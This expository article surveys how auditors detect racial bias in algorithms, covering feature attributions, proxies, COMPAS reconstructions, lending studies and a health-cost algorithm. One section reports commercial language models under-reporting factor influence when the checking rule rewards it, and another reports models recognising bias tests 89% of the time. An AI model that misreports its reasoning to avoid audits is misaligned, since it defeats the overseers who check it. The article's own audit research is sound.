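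| What determines the risk of arrest | True gap | Gap using most likely race | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone (60% or 20%) | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Neighbourhood alone (60% or 20%) | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.96 |

In the first row, both methods mix Black and white people together and understate the gap. In the second, police arrest more people of every race in the mostly Black neighbourhoods. Assigning each person their most likely race then compares neighbourhoods rather than races and overstates the racial gap by two thirds. Using probabilities gives the right answer. Prior arrests account for the whole gap in every cell, so their attribution is off by as much as the estimated gap is. Using each person's most likely race would also lower the inspector's AUC in the first row from 0.70 to 0.62.

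An auditor can't tell from the data which row applies without knowing the true race of at least some people. If the audited model uses addresses, attributions for address will also help to predict inferred race even where they carry little information about a person's actual race, because inferred race is itself partly a function of address.

### Proxies and legitimate predictors

An auditor who has traced a gap to a feature still has to ask whether the model should use it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) discusses a US Federal Reserve definition, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because of its association with a group. Lundberg's shopping score clearly fits this definition, since it helped predict recorded defaults only as a clue to sex. A prior arrest would not be a proxy in this sense if it also predicted reoffending among people of the same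 race. But reoffending is usually measured by new arrests, so heavier policing of some people could make their past arrests predict their future ones.

Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, prefers a definition that does not depend on the outcome. Under it, a feature's proxy capacity is how strongly its most revealing value indicates membership of a group. An average measure such as AUC can miss this. If a feature applies to 1% of Black people and no white people, an inspector given only that feature would have an AUC of 0.505, barely above chance. But everyone with the feature is Black, and a model could penalise all of them.

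Sharma's test flags a feature if, for some value or range of values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population and $B$ is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Fixing $B$ keeps the standard equal for large and small groups. If the auditor instead flagged any value for which 95% of people belonged to the group, the value would have to be 19 times as common inside a group that makes up half the population, but 614 times as common inside a group that makes up 3%.

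In the invented population, a prior arrest is three times as common among Black people as among white people. It counts as a proxy if the auditor sets $B$ at 2 but not at 10, and the data give no reason to prefer either number. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation using the test, and suggests looking at features that people already accept. Credit scores, for example, differ clearly between demographic groups, but lenders and their reviewers treat them as legitimate. An auditor who uses them as a benchmark relies on the judgement that made them acceptable, which Sharma's test does not examine.

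A feature can also help a model predict while revealing a protected trait. The length of a person's credit history helps a lender predict repayment, but a very long history shows that the person is old. Sharma suggests capping the feature's value so that it keeps some predictive power but reveals less about age. Someone still has to decide how much it may reveal.

Begley and colleagues make the decision explicit by letting the auditor name "resolving variables", features that a model may fairly use to treat people differently. Their method then compares only people with the same values of those variables. If the auditor names prior arrests, the race-blind rule shows no gap, because everyone with a prior arrest scores 6 and everyone else scores 2. Otherwise, the gap is 1.6 points. The rule, the data and each person's attributions are the same in both cases.

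## Do the attributions describe the model that makes the decisions?

Attributions describe the model that the auditor ran, which is often not the one that makes the decisions. An auditor without access to the deployed model usually trains a surrogate on public records and computes attributions for that instead. Access to the deployed model removes this problem, but the attributions still depend on how its owner coded the features. A language model that reads résumés takes text as input, so it has no race column for the auditor to change.

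### How much of COMPAS outsiders can see

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* describes COMPAS as combining 137 questions into risk classifications, and many researchers have written as if every risk score used all of them. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, rejected that description in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 paper. The company said most of the questions assess people's needs and the risk assessment "has six inputs only". According to its *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, race is not one of the six.

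The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score, without the weights:

$$\text{score}=-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{vocation/education}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

The last three terms are subscales, which combine several questionnaire items each. (If equivant counts a subscale as one input, that would explain why its figure is so low.) Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, listed the items behind each subscale and how many of them they could work out from public records:

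| Subscale | Items | Available to outsiders | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 5 | 3 | Violence |
| History of violence | 9 | 8 | Violence |
| Vocation and education | 12 | 0 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0 | General |

Outsiders therefore had 11 of the 26 items used in the violence score and 4 of the 26 used in the general score. Three of the five features in Watson's imitation of the violence score (race, sex and the current charge) do not appear in that score's formula.

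A surrogate can use age, as well as race, to stand in for missing items. If younger defendants tend to give higher-risk answers about work and school, a surrogate that lacks those answers will make COMPAS appear to depend on age more than it does.

### Reading the age curve from the lowest scores

ProPublica's 2016 investigation included a regression that predicted who would get a higher COMPAS score. Race had a large coefficient even with controls for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and her co-authors argued that this finding rested on a wrong assumption about age. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* said in its first version (2018) that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The 2020 version corrected this to say that ProPublica had sorted people into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band alike.

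The objection is much the same either way. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white defendants. If a regression understates how much youth raises the score, it can wrongly attribute the difference in scores to race.

Rudin and colleagues estimated the effect of age despite the missing items by looking at the people with the lowest scores at each age. They used the raw scores, which Northpointe converts to the ten-point scale. In the formula, only the two age terms can lower a score. Someone with no criminal history, no other risk factors and a first arrest at their current age should therefore have the lowest possible score for that age. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone. The missing items can't distort this edge because they add nothing to these people's scores.

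The method assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms and that none of them is negative except the age terms. It also assumes that the data include people with the minimum on every subscale. The researchers could check this for criminal history but not for work, school or substance abuse. If every 19-year-old in the data had some work or school risk factor, for example, the edge would be too high at 19, and those points would appear on the curve as an effect of youth.

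If the published formula were right, the edge would be a straight line. It turned out to be a curve that is steepest for the youngest defendants:

| Age | Fall in the raw violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.026 |

On this curve, an 18-year-old scores about 0.6 points more than a 21-year-old with the same record, while a 50-year-old scores only 0.08 more than a 53-year-old. A regression that puts young adults in one broad age band misses most of the steep part. The curve for the general score is flatter, falling by 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by 0.021 after 50.

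### What remained of race

Rudin and her co-authors then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained four types of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by 1.7% to 3.2%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after age and criminal history are taken into account.

However, a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. The largest gain for the general score reduced the error from 0.521 to 0.506. If race added a constant amount to the remainder and the two groups were the same size, that gain would correspond to a gap of about 0.25 raw points. On the fitted curve, someone under 33 would have to be more than four years younger for their score to rise by the same amount.

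Even a gap of that size would not mean that the formula uses race, since the missing answers about work and school could produce it. The reconstruction also does not affect the unequal false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated without the regression. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defines the question as whether higher scores are "distributed unequally between black and white defendants", which can be answered without knowing what is in the formula. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

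Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the published formula a "clearly informal description" and saying that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Their reply allows for a curved effect of age, so it supports the reconstruction more than it undermines it.

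Two of their other objections were stronger. Rudin and colleagues had tested whether the remainder still depended on age by comparing models with and without age, but had left age at first arrest, a good predictor of age, in both. They had also counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their original finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

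### Similar predictions, different attributions

Outsiders can disagree like this because many formulas fit the same scores about equally well. Researchers call a group of models with similar predictions a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that these models can still behave differently on other inputs.

Two models that give the same output for every possible record have the same marginal attributions. But an auditor usually knows only that two models agree on some people, and often only that they make the same decisions. The invented rule detains the same people with or without its extra point for race, but race's marginal attribution for the Black defendant is 0.5 with the point and zero without it.

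One model's attributions may not describe another model, even if both give everyone the same score. Suppose again that the invented town is completely segregated, and that the court gives the extra point for living in the Black neighbourhood instead of for being Black. Every resident keeps the same score, but the marginal attribution for race falls from 0.5 to zero. The two rules would give different scores only to people the town doesn't have, such as Black residents of the white neighbourhood, so an auditor with every resident's score could not work out which rule the court uses.

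*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared how they ranked the features for people who got the same yes-or-no answer from all five. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression.

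In the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both types of model rated as high risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the boosted trees and age in the logistic regression. In census data on income, sex was typically among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the boosted trees. An auditor could therefore find evidence of sex discrimination with one surrogate and miss it with the other.

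Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn the product, while a logistic regression can only add terms and spreads the credit over related features. More data would not remove that difference. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the models agreed only on yes or no, and the study used different SHAP algorithms for the two types. With LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around each prediction, the gap in average correlation was 0.078 instead of 0.261. (Thackshanaramana's explanation is that LIME's linear approximation hides some of the real difference.)

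The same problem can undermine an audit of a working system. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) revisits an investigation of Amazon's product rankings by the news site The Markup, which had trained a surrogate on listings collected from Amazon's website. Rawal and colleagues trained several surrogates with accuracies between 69% and 72%, and the most important features differed between them. Amazon could dismiss any single result as a product of the auditor's choice of surrogate.

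The alternative, also called Rule of Thumb, uses only the recorded inputs and outputs. It learns one function per feature while hiding features at random, so that the functions add up to a reasonable guess at the output whichever features are known. A feature's importance is how much knowing it changes the guess. In the Amazon data, the method showed that it mattered whether Amazon was the seller, which the surrogates had not shown.

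The auditor still has to fit a model, though, and the result, like a conditional attribution, can give importance to a feature that the system doesn't use. An auditor who wants to know whether a formula uses race could instead report how widely dependence on race varies among all the models that imitate the formula well. Rudin and colleagues mention a 2019 analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that did this for COMPAS and found the models that depend most and least on race. If the lowest dependence is close to zero, the auditor can't conclude from the data that COMPAS itself depends on race.

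### Recoding age and race

An auditor with the real model can get different attributions by changing how a feature is encoded. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used 2018 census records from Virginia to train one model to predict income and another to predict public health insurance. They then kept each model fixed and recoded the data they gave to SHAP.

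For one person in the income data, exact age had an attribution of 0.99, the largest of any feature. Sorting ages into 12 equal bands and replacing each age with its band's median reduced the attribution to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place. The model had not changed, but it now received slightly different ages for this person and for everyone in the comparison. Where predictions change steeply with age, a shift of a few years can remove much of the attribution.

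Recoding race had an even larger effect. The importance of race in the insurance model fell almost to zero when Black and white people shared one category and everyone else shared another. Changing a person's race from Black to white then leaves the model's input unchanged, so the attribution can't show any difference in how the model treats the two groups.

Checking whether the attributions added up to the model's prediction would not have exposed the problem. Hwang and colleagues found that the attributions still added up to the original yes-or-no prediction for at least 98% of people after the changes to race, and for at least 88% after the changes to age.

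In a separate experiment, they retrained the income model on each version of the data, and age moved by up to 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Those attributions describe different models, so some of the movement may correctly reflect differences between the models.

Even an ordinary coding of race needs care, because software often turns race into several yes-or-no columns. A biased lending decision might then be credited partly to "Black: yes" and partly to "white: no". Hwang and colleagues add the attributions for these columns together, since an auditor who reads only one of them could understate the role of race. Replacing all the race columns as a unit is safer still. Otherwise, the software may test the model on someone who is both Black and white, or who has no race, even though everyone in the data has exactly one.

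### Models that read text

Employers can now ask a language model to screen résumés. A name, a college or a club may suggest the applicant's race, but an auditor can't always change one of these without affecting the meaning of the rest of the résumé. Removing words at random also leaves broken sentences that no applicant would send.

The number of queries is another obstacle. According to Rawal and colleagues, SHAP by default makes 500 extra queries to explain a single answer. In their test without a graphics processor, on a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per case. Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds to set up and then less than a tenth of a millisecond per case, because it reuses answers that the model has already given.

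The researchers also used Rule of Thumb to explain how OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano selected résumés for a job in information technology. They added race, gender and political orientation as extra features, and all three had negligible importance. But many of the résumés came from teachers, bankers and other people outside the field, so occupation could account for most of the decisions. The analysis could have missed a small racial difference in selection among equally qualified IT workers.

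Most audits of language models use a simpler method, changing the applicant's name and comparing the answers. For one application, this amounts to a one-to-one comparison in which the name is the only feature. Such audits have found bias both for and against minority applicants. One 2026 study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side.

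In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They wrote 40 names into 12 profiles for each field and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with white names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage in the charity study. A larger follow-up on hiring ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black names, less than the largest penalty in the charity study (0.067). The results for lending and medicine were too imprecise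 to rule out a penalty of that size.

The order in which applicants were listed mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Still, an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake an effect of order for one of race.

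When Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black and white names on the same applications, changing the wording of the instructions had an effect of 0.01 points on the racial difference in ratings. In an earlier test, the change had seemed to reverse the difference, by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names in that test were on different applications.

They also found that the models always ranked four applications as tied when only the names differed, and did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These ties may therefore show little about how a model would treat real applicants with different records, so the researchers based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, balanced so that each racial group had the same mix of quality.

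### Asking the model which factors mattered

A language model can also write an explanation of its own decision, which may sound plausible without being true. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to rate how much each factor influenced an answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor can check a rating by replacing the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. The correct rating for factor $j$ is

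$$\Delta_j=P\bigl(M(x^{\setminus j,v})\neq M(x)\bigr)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's original answer and $x^{\setminus j,v}$ is the same input with factor $j$ replaced by a random alternative $v$. The penalty for a rating is the squared difference between it and the observed share of changed answers.

Suppose that replacing a candidate's race would change the model's answer half the time, and that the auditor tries three replacements. An honest rating of 0.5 still has an average penalty of 0.083, because three trials cannot split evenly. That is lower than the average penalty of 0.333 for a rating of 0, provided the auditor checks race whatever rating the model gives.

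Suppose the auditor saves money by checking mainly the factors that the model rates as important. A model that rates every factor at 0 then avoids all checks and penalties, so it does better than one that reports honestly. Zhang and colleagues prove that reserving some of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report can restore the incentive to report honestly. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models switched almost completely between under-reporting and honest reporting as the checking rule changed.

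That experiment shows how models respond to an explicit reward for under-reporting, which an employer's screening model would not normally have. It still gives auditors a reason to check the effect of race every time, not only when a model mentions it. Auditors should also replace related clues together. If both a name and a club suggest the applicant's race, replacing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

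### The access an auditor needs

A model's owner can make its attributions show no sign of bias while the model continues to discriminate. An auditor who relies on the owner for the model, the data and the coding must therefore trust the owner to be honest.

At a minimum, the auditor needs to run the deployed model on records the auditor chooses. In the segregated town, a single query about a Black resident of the white neighbourhood would show which rule the court uses. The auditor also needs the original records and the code that converts them into the model's inputs, to check whether two racial groups share a category. For a language model, the auditor needs the exact version, instructions and answer format that the organisation uses. With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor could also look for activity that tracks an applicant's race and test whether removing it changes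 the answer.

The auditor can check that this model makes the decisions by rerunning past cases through it, preferably using records from courts or applicants rather than from the model's owner. Rudin and colleagues note that a COMPAS score should be the direct output of a computer program, with no noise apart from typing errors. The right program with the right inputs should therefore reproduce past scores exactly, while a surrogate would only approximate them.

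Auditors often get much less than this. Rawal and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act lets regulators see a system's test data and outputs, but does not always let them try new inputs. Northpointe said in its 2020 reply that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the tool's variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that this access does not extend to the person who receives the score.

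Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found a mistake on his form, but without the formula he could not show that it had changed the score.

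## Do attributions help people find and reduce racial bias?

Even accurate attributions for the right model are useful only if someone can act on them. A developer might use them to find the features behind a racial gap and build a fairer model. A loan officer or judge might use them to notice a biased prediction and overrule it. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly in lending, and neither has worked reliably.

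### Finding the features behind a lending gap

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with the research non-profit FinRegLab to test seven companies' tools for helping lenders examine their models. They also tested open-source tools based on SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature's values are shuffled.

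The models used records from a US credit bureau to predict which credit card applicants would default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used a small subset of the 652 features, while boosted trees and a larger neural network used all of them. None of the models used race. The researchers inferred race from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with white applicants.

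They measured accuracy by AUC and disparity in two ways. The adverse impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses, is the minority approval rate divided by the white approval rate. The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average predicted risks, in standard deviations. The adverse impact ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for the boosted trees and 0.81 for the larger neural network. These gaps are probably larger than those in practice, because lenders normally check a model for bias and revise it before using it, and nobody had done that here.

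Most of the companies named the ten features that contributed most to each model's disparity. To check a named feature, the researchers resampled the applicants so that the feature had the same distribution in both groups. In the boosted trees, this raised the approval ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a feature chosen at random. Equalising the top three features raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random ones.

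The successful tools combined a feature's correlation with race and its importance to the model. Those that measured importance with SHAP beat random choice in 98% of the single-feature tests of the approval ratio, compared with 19% for tools that did not measure importance.

The tools often disagreed about which features mattered. These are the average numbers of features, out of ten, that two tools had in common:

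| Tools compared | Simple models | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tools | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| All tools using SHAP | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Tools that did not measure importance | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Two lenders could therefore examine the same complex model with SHAP and get lists with only two features in common. Some of the disagreement came from near-duplicate features, such as two measures of the same card balance. When Blattner and Spiess counted features of the same kind as a match, the overlap rose from 2.1 features to 3.6. The first row is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only three tools.

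### Deleting features and searching for better models

The companies also had to propose fairer models with similar accuracy, which US lenders have a legal reason to look for. Two companies recommended deleting the features most related to the disparity and retraining. For the boosted trees, one proposal narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. In an earlier summary of the project under the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) concluded that finding the main drivers of a disparity may be less useful for reducing it in machine learning models than in traditional lending models.

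Three automated methods did better:

- The first trained the model to reduce prediction errors and the racial gap together, and varied the weight on each to produce a range of models.
- The second added adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to detect race from the first one's predictions and the first is penalised when it succeeds.
- The third tried many combinations of features and settings without using race, and left the choice among the resulting models to people.

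With a cutoff of 20% predicted risk, the original boosted trees approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants. The fairest alternatives from the three methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and white approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points. Raising the approval ratio by about 0.10 typically lowered AUC by about 0.025. The fairest models also approved more people who went on to default. The improvements largely persisted in a second population with a larger share of minority applicants.

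The automated methods had an advantage in this comparison because at least two of them directly optimised a measure of disparity. Blattner and Spiess suspect that each method did best on the measure it targeted. The credit bureau had also hidden the names of some features, which made it harder for the companies to redesign a feature instead of deleting it.

Deleting features did sometimes improve the logistic regression, although the researchers had replaced the deleted features with newly selected ones. It also made one company's own model much fairer by the approval ratio, but not by the standardised mean difference. The study is good evidence against automatically deleting the top features on a list, but the researchers did not test what an experienced developer could do with the same list.

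### Why deleting a feature can change so little

An attribution describes the current model. If a developer deletes a feature and retrains, the new model can recover much of the same information from correlated features.

For example, a court that detains everyone with a prior arrest releases 40% of Black people and 80% of white people in the invented population, a ratio of 0.5. A marginal attribution assigns the whole gap to prior arrests. Suppose the court deletes that feature, and the retrained model relies on previous court appearances instead. Whether someone has a previous court appearance matches whether they have a prior arrest for nine people in ten, regardless of race or arrest record. The court now releases 42% of Black people and 74% of white people, a ratio of 0.57. The disparity barely changes, but 10% of people get a different decision. If prior arrests were the better predictor,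 the new decisions are less accurate overall. With several such proxies, the model could infer prior arrests more accurately, and the ratio would move back towards 0.5.

Begley and colleagues' census model likewise kept most of its gap after they trained it to stop responding to sex.

Correlation also explains why the resampling test had such large effects. Resampling applicants to equalise bankruptcies also changes how often the two groups have other debt problems. In another test, Blattner and Spiess directly changed only the ten named features. The standardised mean difference for the boosted trees fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The approval ratio, at a stricter cutoff than before, got worse on average, from 0.63 to 0.51. One reason may be that, in a complex model, the same change to a feature can lower one applicant's predicted risk and raise another's.

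A feature at the top of the list may therefore represent a cluster of related features. Blattner and Spiess suggest measuring the importance of such clusters instead of single features. Deleting the feature also discards everything it reveals about default, including differences between people of the same race. An automated search can keep some of that information by reducing the feature's weight while adjusting the weights of many others.

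### Choosing a model by its reliance on race

Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023) argue in *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending* that lenders can use attributions to choose a fairer model. They studied 157,269 New York mortgage applications from 2017. All the applications met the requirements of a government-backed guarantor, but lenders still declined 6% of them. They trained models to predict these refusals from seven features, including whether the applicant was Black or white. Race received about 33% of the total attribution in a logistic regression and 4% in a random forest. The random forest was at least as accurate, so they called it ethically preferable.

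The 33% figure is unreliable because the researchers summed positive and negative attributions across applicants. If a rule adds up its terms and each applicant is compared with the average applicant, the positive race attributions of Black applicants and the negative ones of white applicants cancel out. The total can then be close to zero however heavily the rule uses race.

The totals also changed with the method used to balance declined and approved loans in the data. The total for loan purpose was 467 with one method and −53,261 with another, although its regression coefficient was almost the same. With a third method, race's share of the logistic regression's total works out at 17%, about half the headline figure. Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributes to the spread of predictions, which avoids the cancellation. By that measure, race's share was 8% in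 the logistic regression and 2% in the random forest. The random forest probably relies less on race, but by a smaller margin than the first comparison suggests.

This does not contradict the FinRegLab study, because Agarwal and colleagues compared how much weight the models gave to race, not how many Black and white applicants the models would refuse. The FinRegLab models had large gaps even though none of them used race. A lender who only wanted to stop using race could delete that input.

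Both studies support comparing several finished models instead of trying to repair one. A lender could choose among them based on accuracy and the size of the gap between racial groups, then use attributions to check what the chosen model relies on.

### Whether people notice bias and correct it

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations affect how people judge a model's fairness. They trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race as an input. Each of 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction, at least before the researchers processed the data to reduce racial bias. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation:

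- plus and minus signs showing the weight of each feature, which is the closest to an attribution
- the share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to the defendant's record that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of similar past defendants

Participants rated predictions that depended on race as less fair. This difference was larger when the explanation listed changes that would reverse the prediction than when it showed the weights (p = 0.02). The weights were the same for every defendant, so participants had to work out for themselves when race changed the prediction.

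Fairness ratings also depended on participants' prior views. The roughly one third who considered race a fair or neutral factor did not rate the original model as less fair than one trained on the processed data. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than no explanation.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023) included a group that saw no explanations, but it studied bias against women rather than racial bias. Its 350 online participants saw a model's predictions for ten loan applicants and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The model approved 40% of the women and 60% of the men. Some participants saw each applicant's sex, while others saw the applicant's university. The model counted women's colleges against applicants.

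Just over half of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down, similar to a marginal attribution. The researchers then told everyone that the model's approval rates were unequal. Some of the participants who saw universities were also told which ones were associated with women (full disclosure). Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| Comparison | Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | Women approved | Women's approval rate divided by men's |
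|---|---|---|---|
| Sex visible: chart or no chart | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| University visible: chart or no chart | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| University visible, with chart: after or before full disclosure | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |
| University visible: chart and full disclosure, or neither | −0.46* | – | +0.03 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

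The charts led participants to approve fewer women, both when sex was visible and when the bias worked through universities. They helped participants notice the bias only when sex was visible. Full disclosure improved decisions among people who had charts, but only to about the level of people who had neither charts nor disclosure.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of questioning it. Some participants who saw a women's college marked as a negative wrote that the applicant had not attended a good college. Even after learning of the bias, one wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants still made fairer decisions than the model alone.

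The size of the effect may be specific to this experiment. The researchers assigned sex to real loan records so that women repaid less often than men. Approving fewer women could therefore make decisions more accurate, and the charts improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. A loan officer who knew the repayment records were sound might reasonably follow the model more often than one who suspected they were biased.

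Goyal and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting a protected feature made people see a model as less fair and overrule it more often, even when doing so made the decisions less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations.

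People may do better when they compare whole models. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two text classifiers had less gender bias. The workers saw explanations built from examples in which changing the text did not change the prediction. The study concludes that these explanations helped workers compare the models, but it compared their answers only with random guessing, so it can't show that examples work better than attributions.

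Dodge's and Goyal's participants were also members of the public who judged one person at a time. An auditor usually has more training and compares average attributions across groups. This might make a proxy easier to spot, but neither experiment tested it.

### Aims that researchers have tested

Many claims about explanations and fairness describe what a method is meant to do. In *On Explaining Unfairness*, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) sort methods by whether they are meant to measure unfairness, find its causes or reduce it. Most of the methods they review search for changes to a person's record that would reverse a decision, and only a couple use Shapley values. They say good explanations should help people judge whether a system's rules are justifiable and show those affected how to get a better result in future.

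The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that attributions don't achieve the first aim when bias works through a proxy. Blattner and Spiess tested the second by asking companies what rejected applicants could change within a year to get approved. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of 8 changes per applicant, which would have gotten 80% of the applicants approved. For the boosted trees, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which would have gotten only 36% approved.

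## What do data, outcomes and use show that the model does not?

An attribution covers only the step from a model's inputs to its score. Before that step, institutions collected the records and a developer chose what to predict. Afterwards, someone applies a threshold to the score or uses judgement to make a decision about a person, and an outcome follows. Racial bias at any of these stages can leave the attributions unchanged, so an auditor also needs evidence about the data, the decisions and the outcomes.

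### Predicting costs instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such product at a large academic hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum (*Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*). The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its features included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, so a high score was an advantage.

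Most checks in an ordinary bias audit would have revealed little wrong. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for the 6,079 Black patients and the 50th for the 43,539 white patients, so an auditor who divided this gap among the features would have been explaining a small advantage for Black patients. The score was also roughly calibrated for costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

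Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The explanation was unequal spending, as Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Poverty, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors could all contribute. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts costs accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

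To estimate how many places this cost Black patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
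|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation of the original model would probably have highlighted the cost feature without exposing the unequal access to care behind it. The paper is right about that limit, but a large attribution for past costs could still have been a useful clue. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel used a synthetic version of the hospital data and kept future costs as the label, but removed past costs and demographic features from the inputs. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients, than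 the full model. An auditor who already knew that spending was unequal could have used the attributions to propose removing those inputs.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues began working with the company on a better label for a future version.

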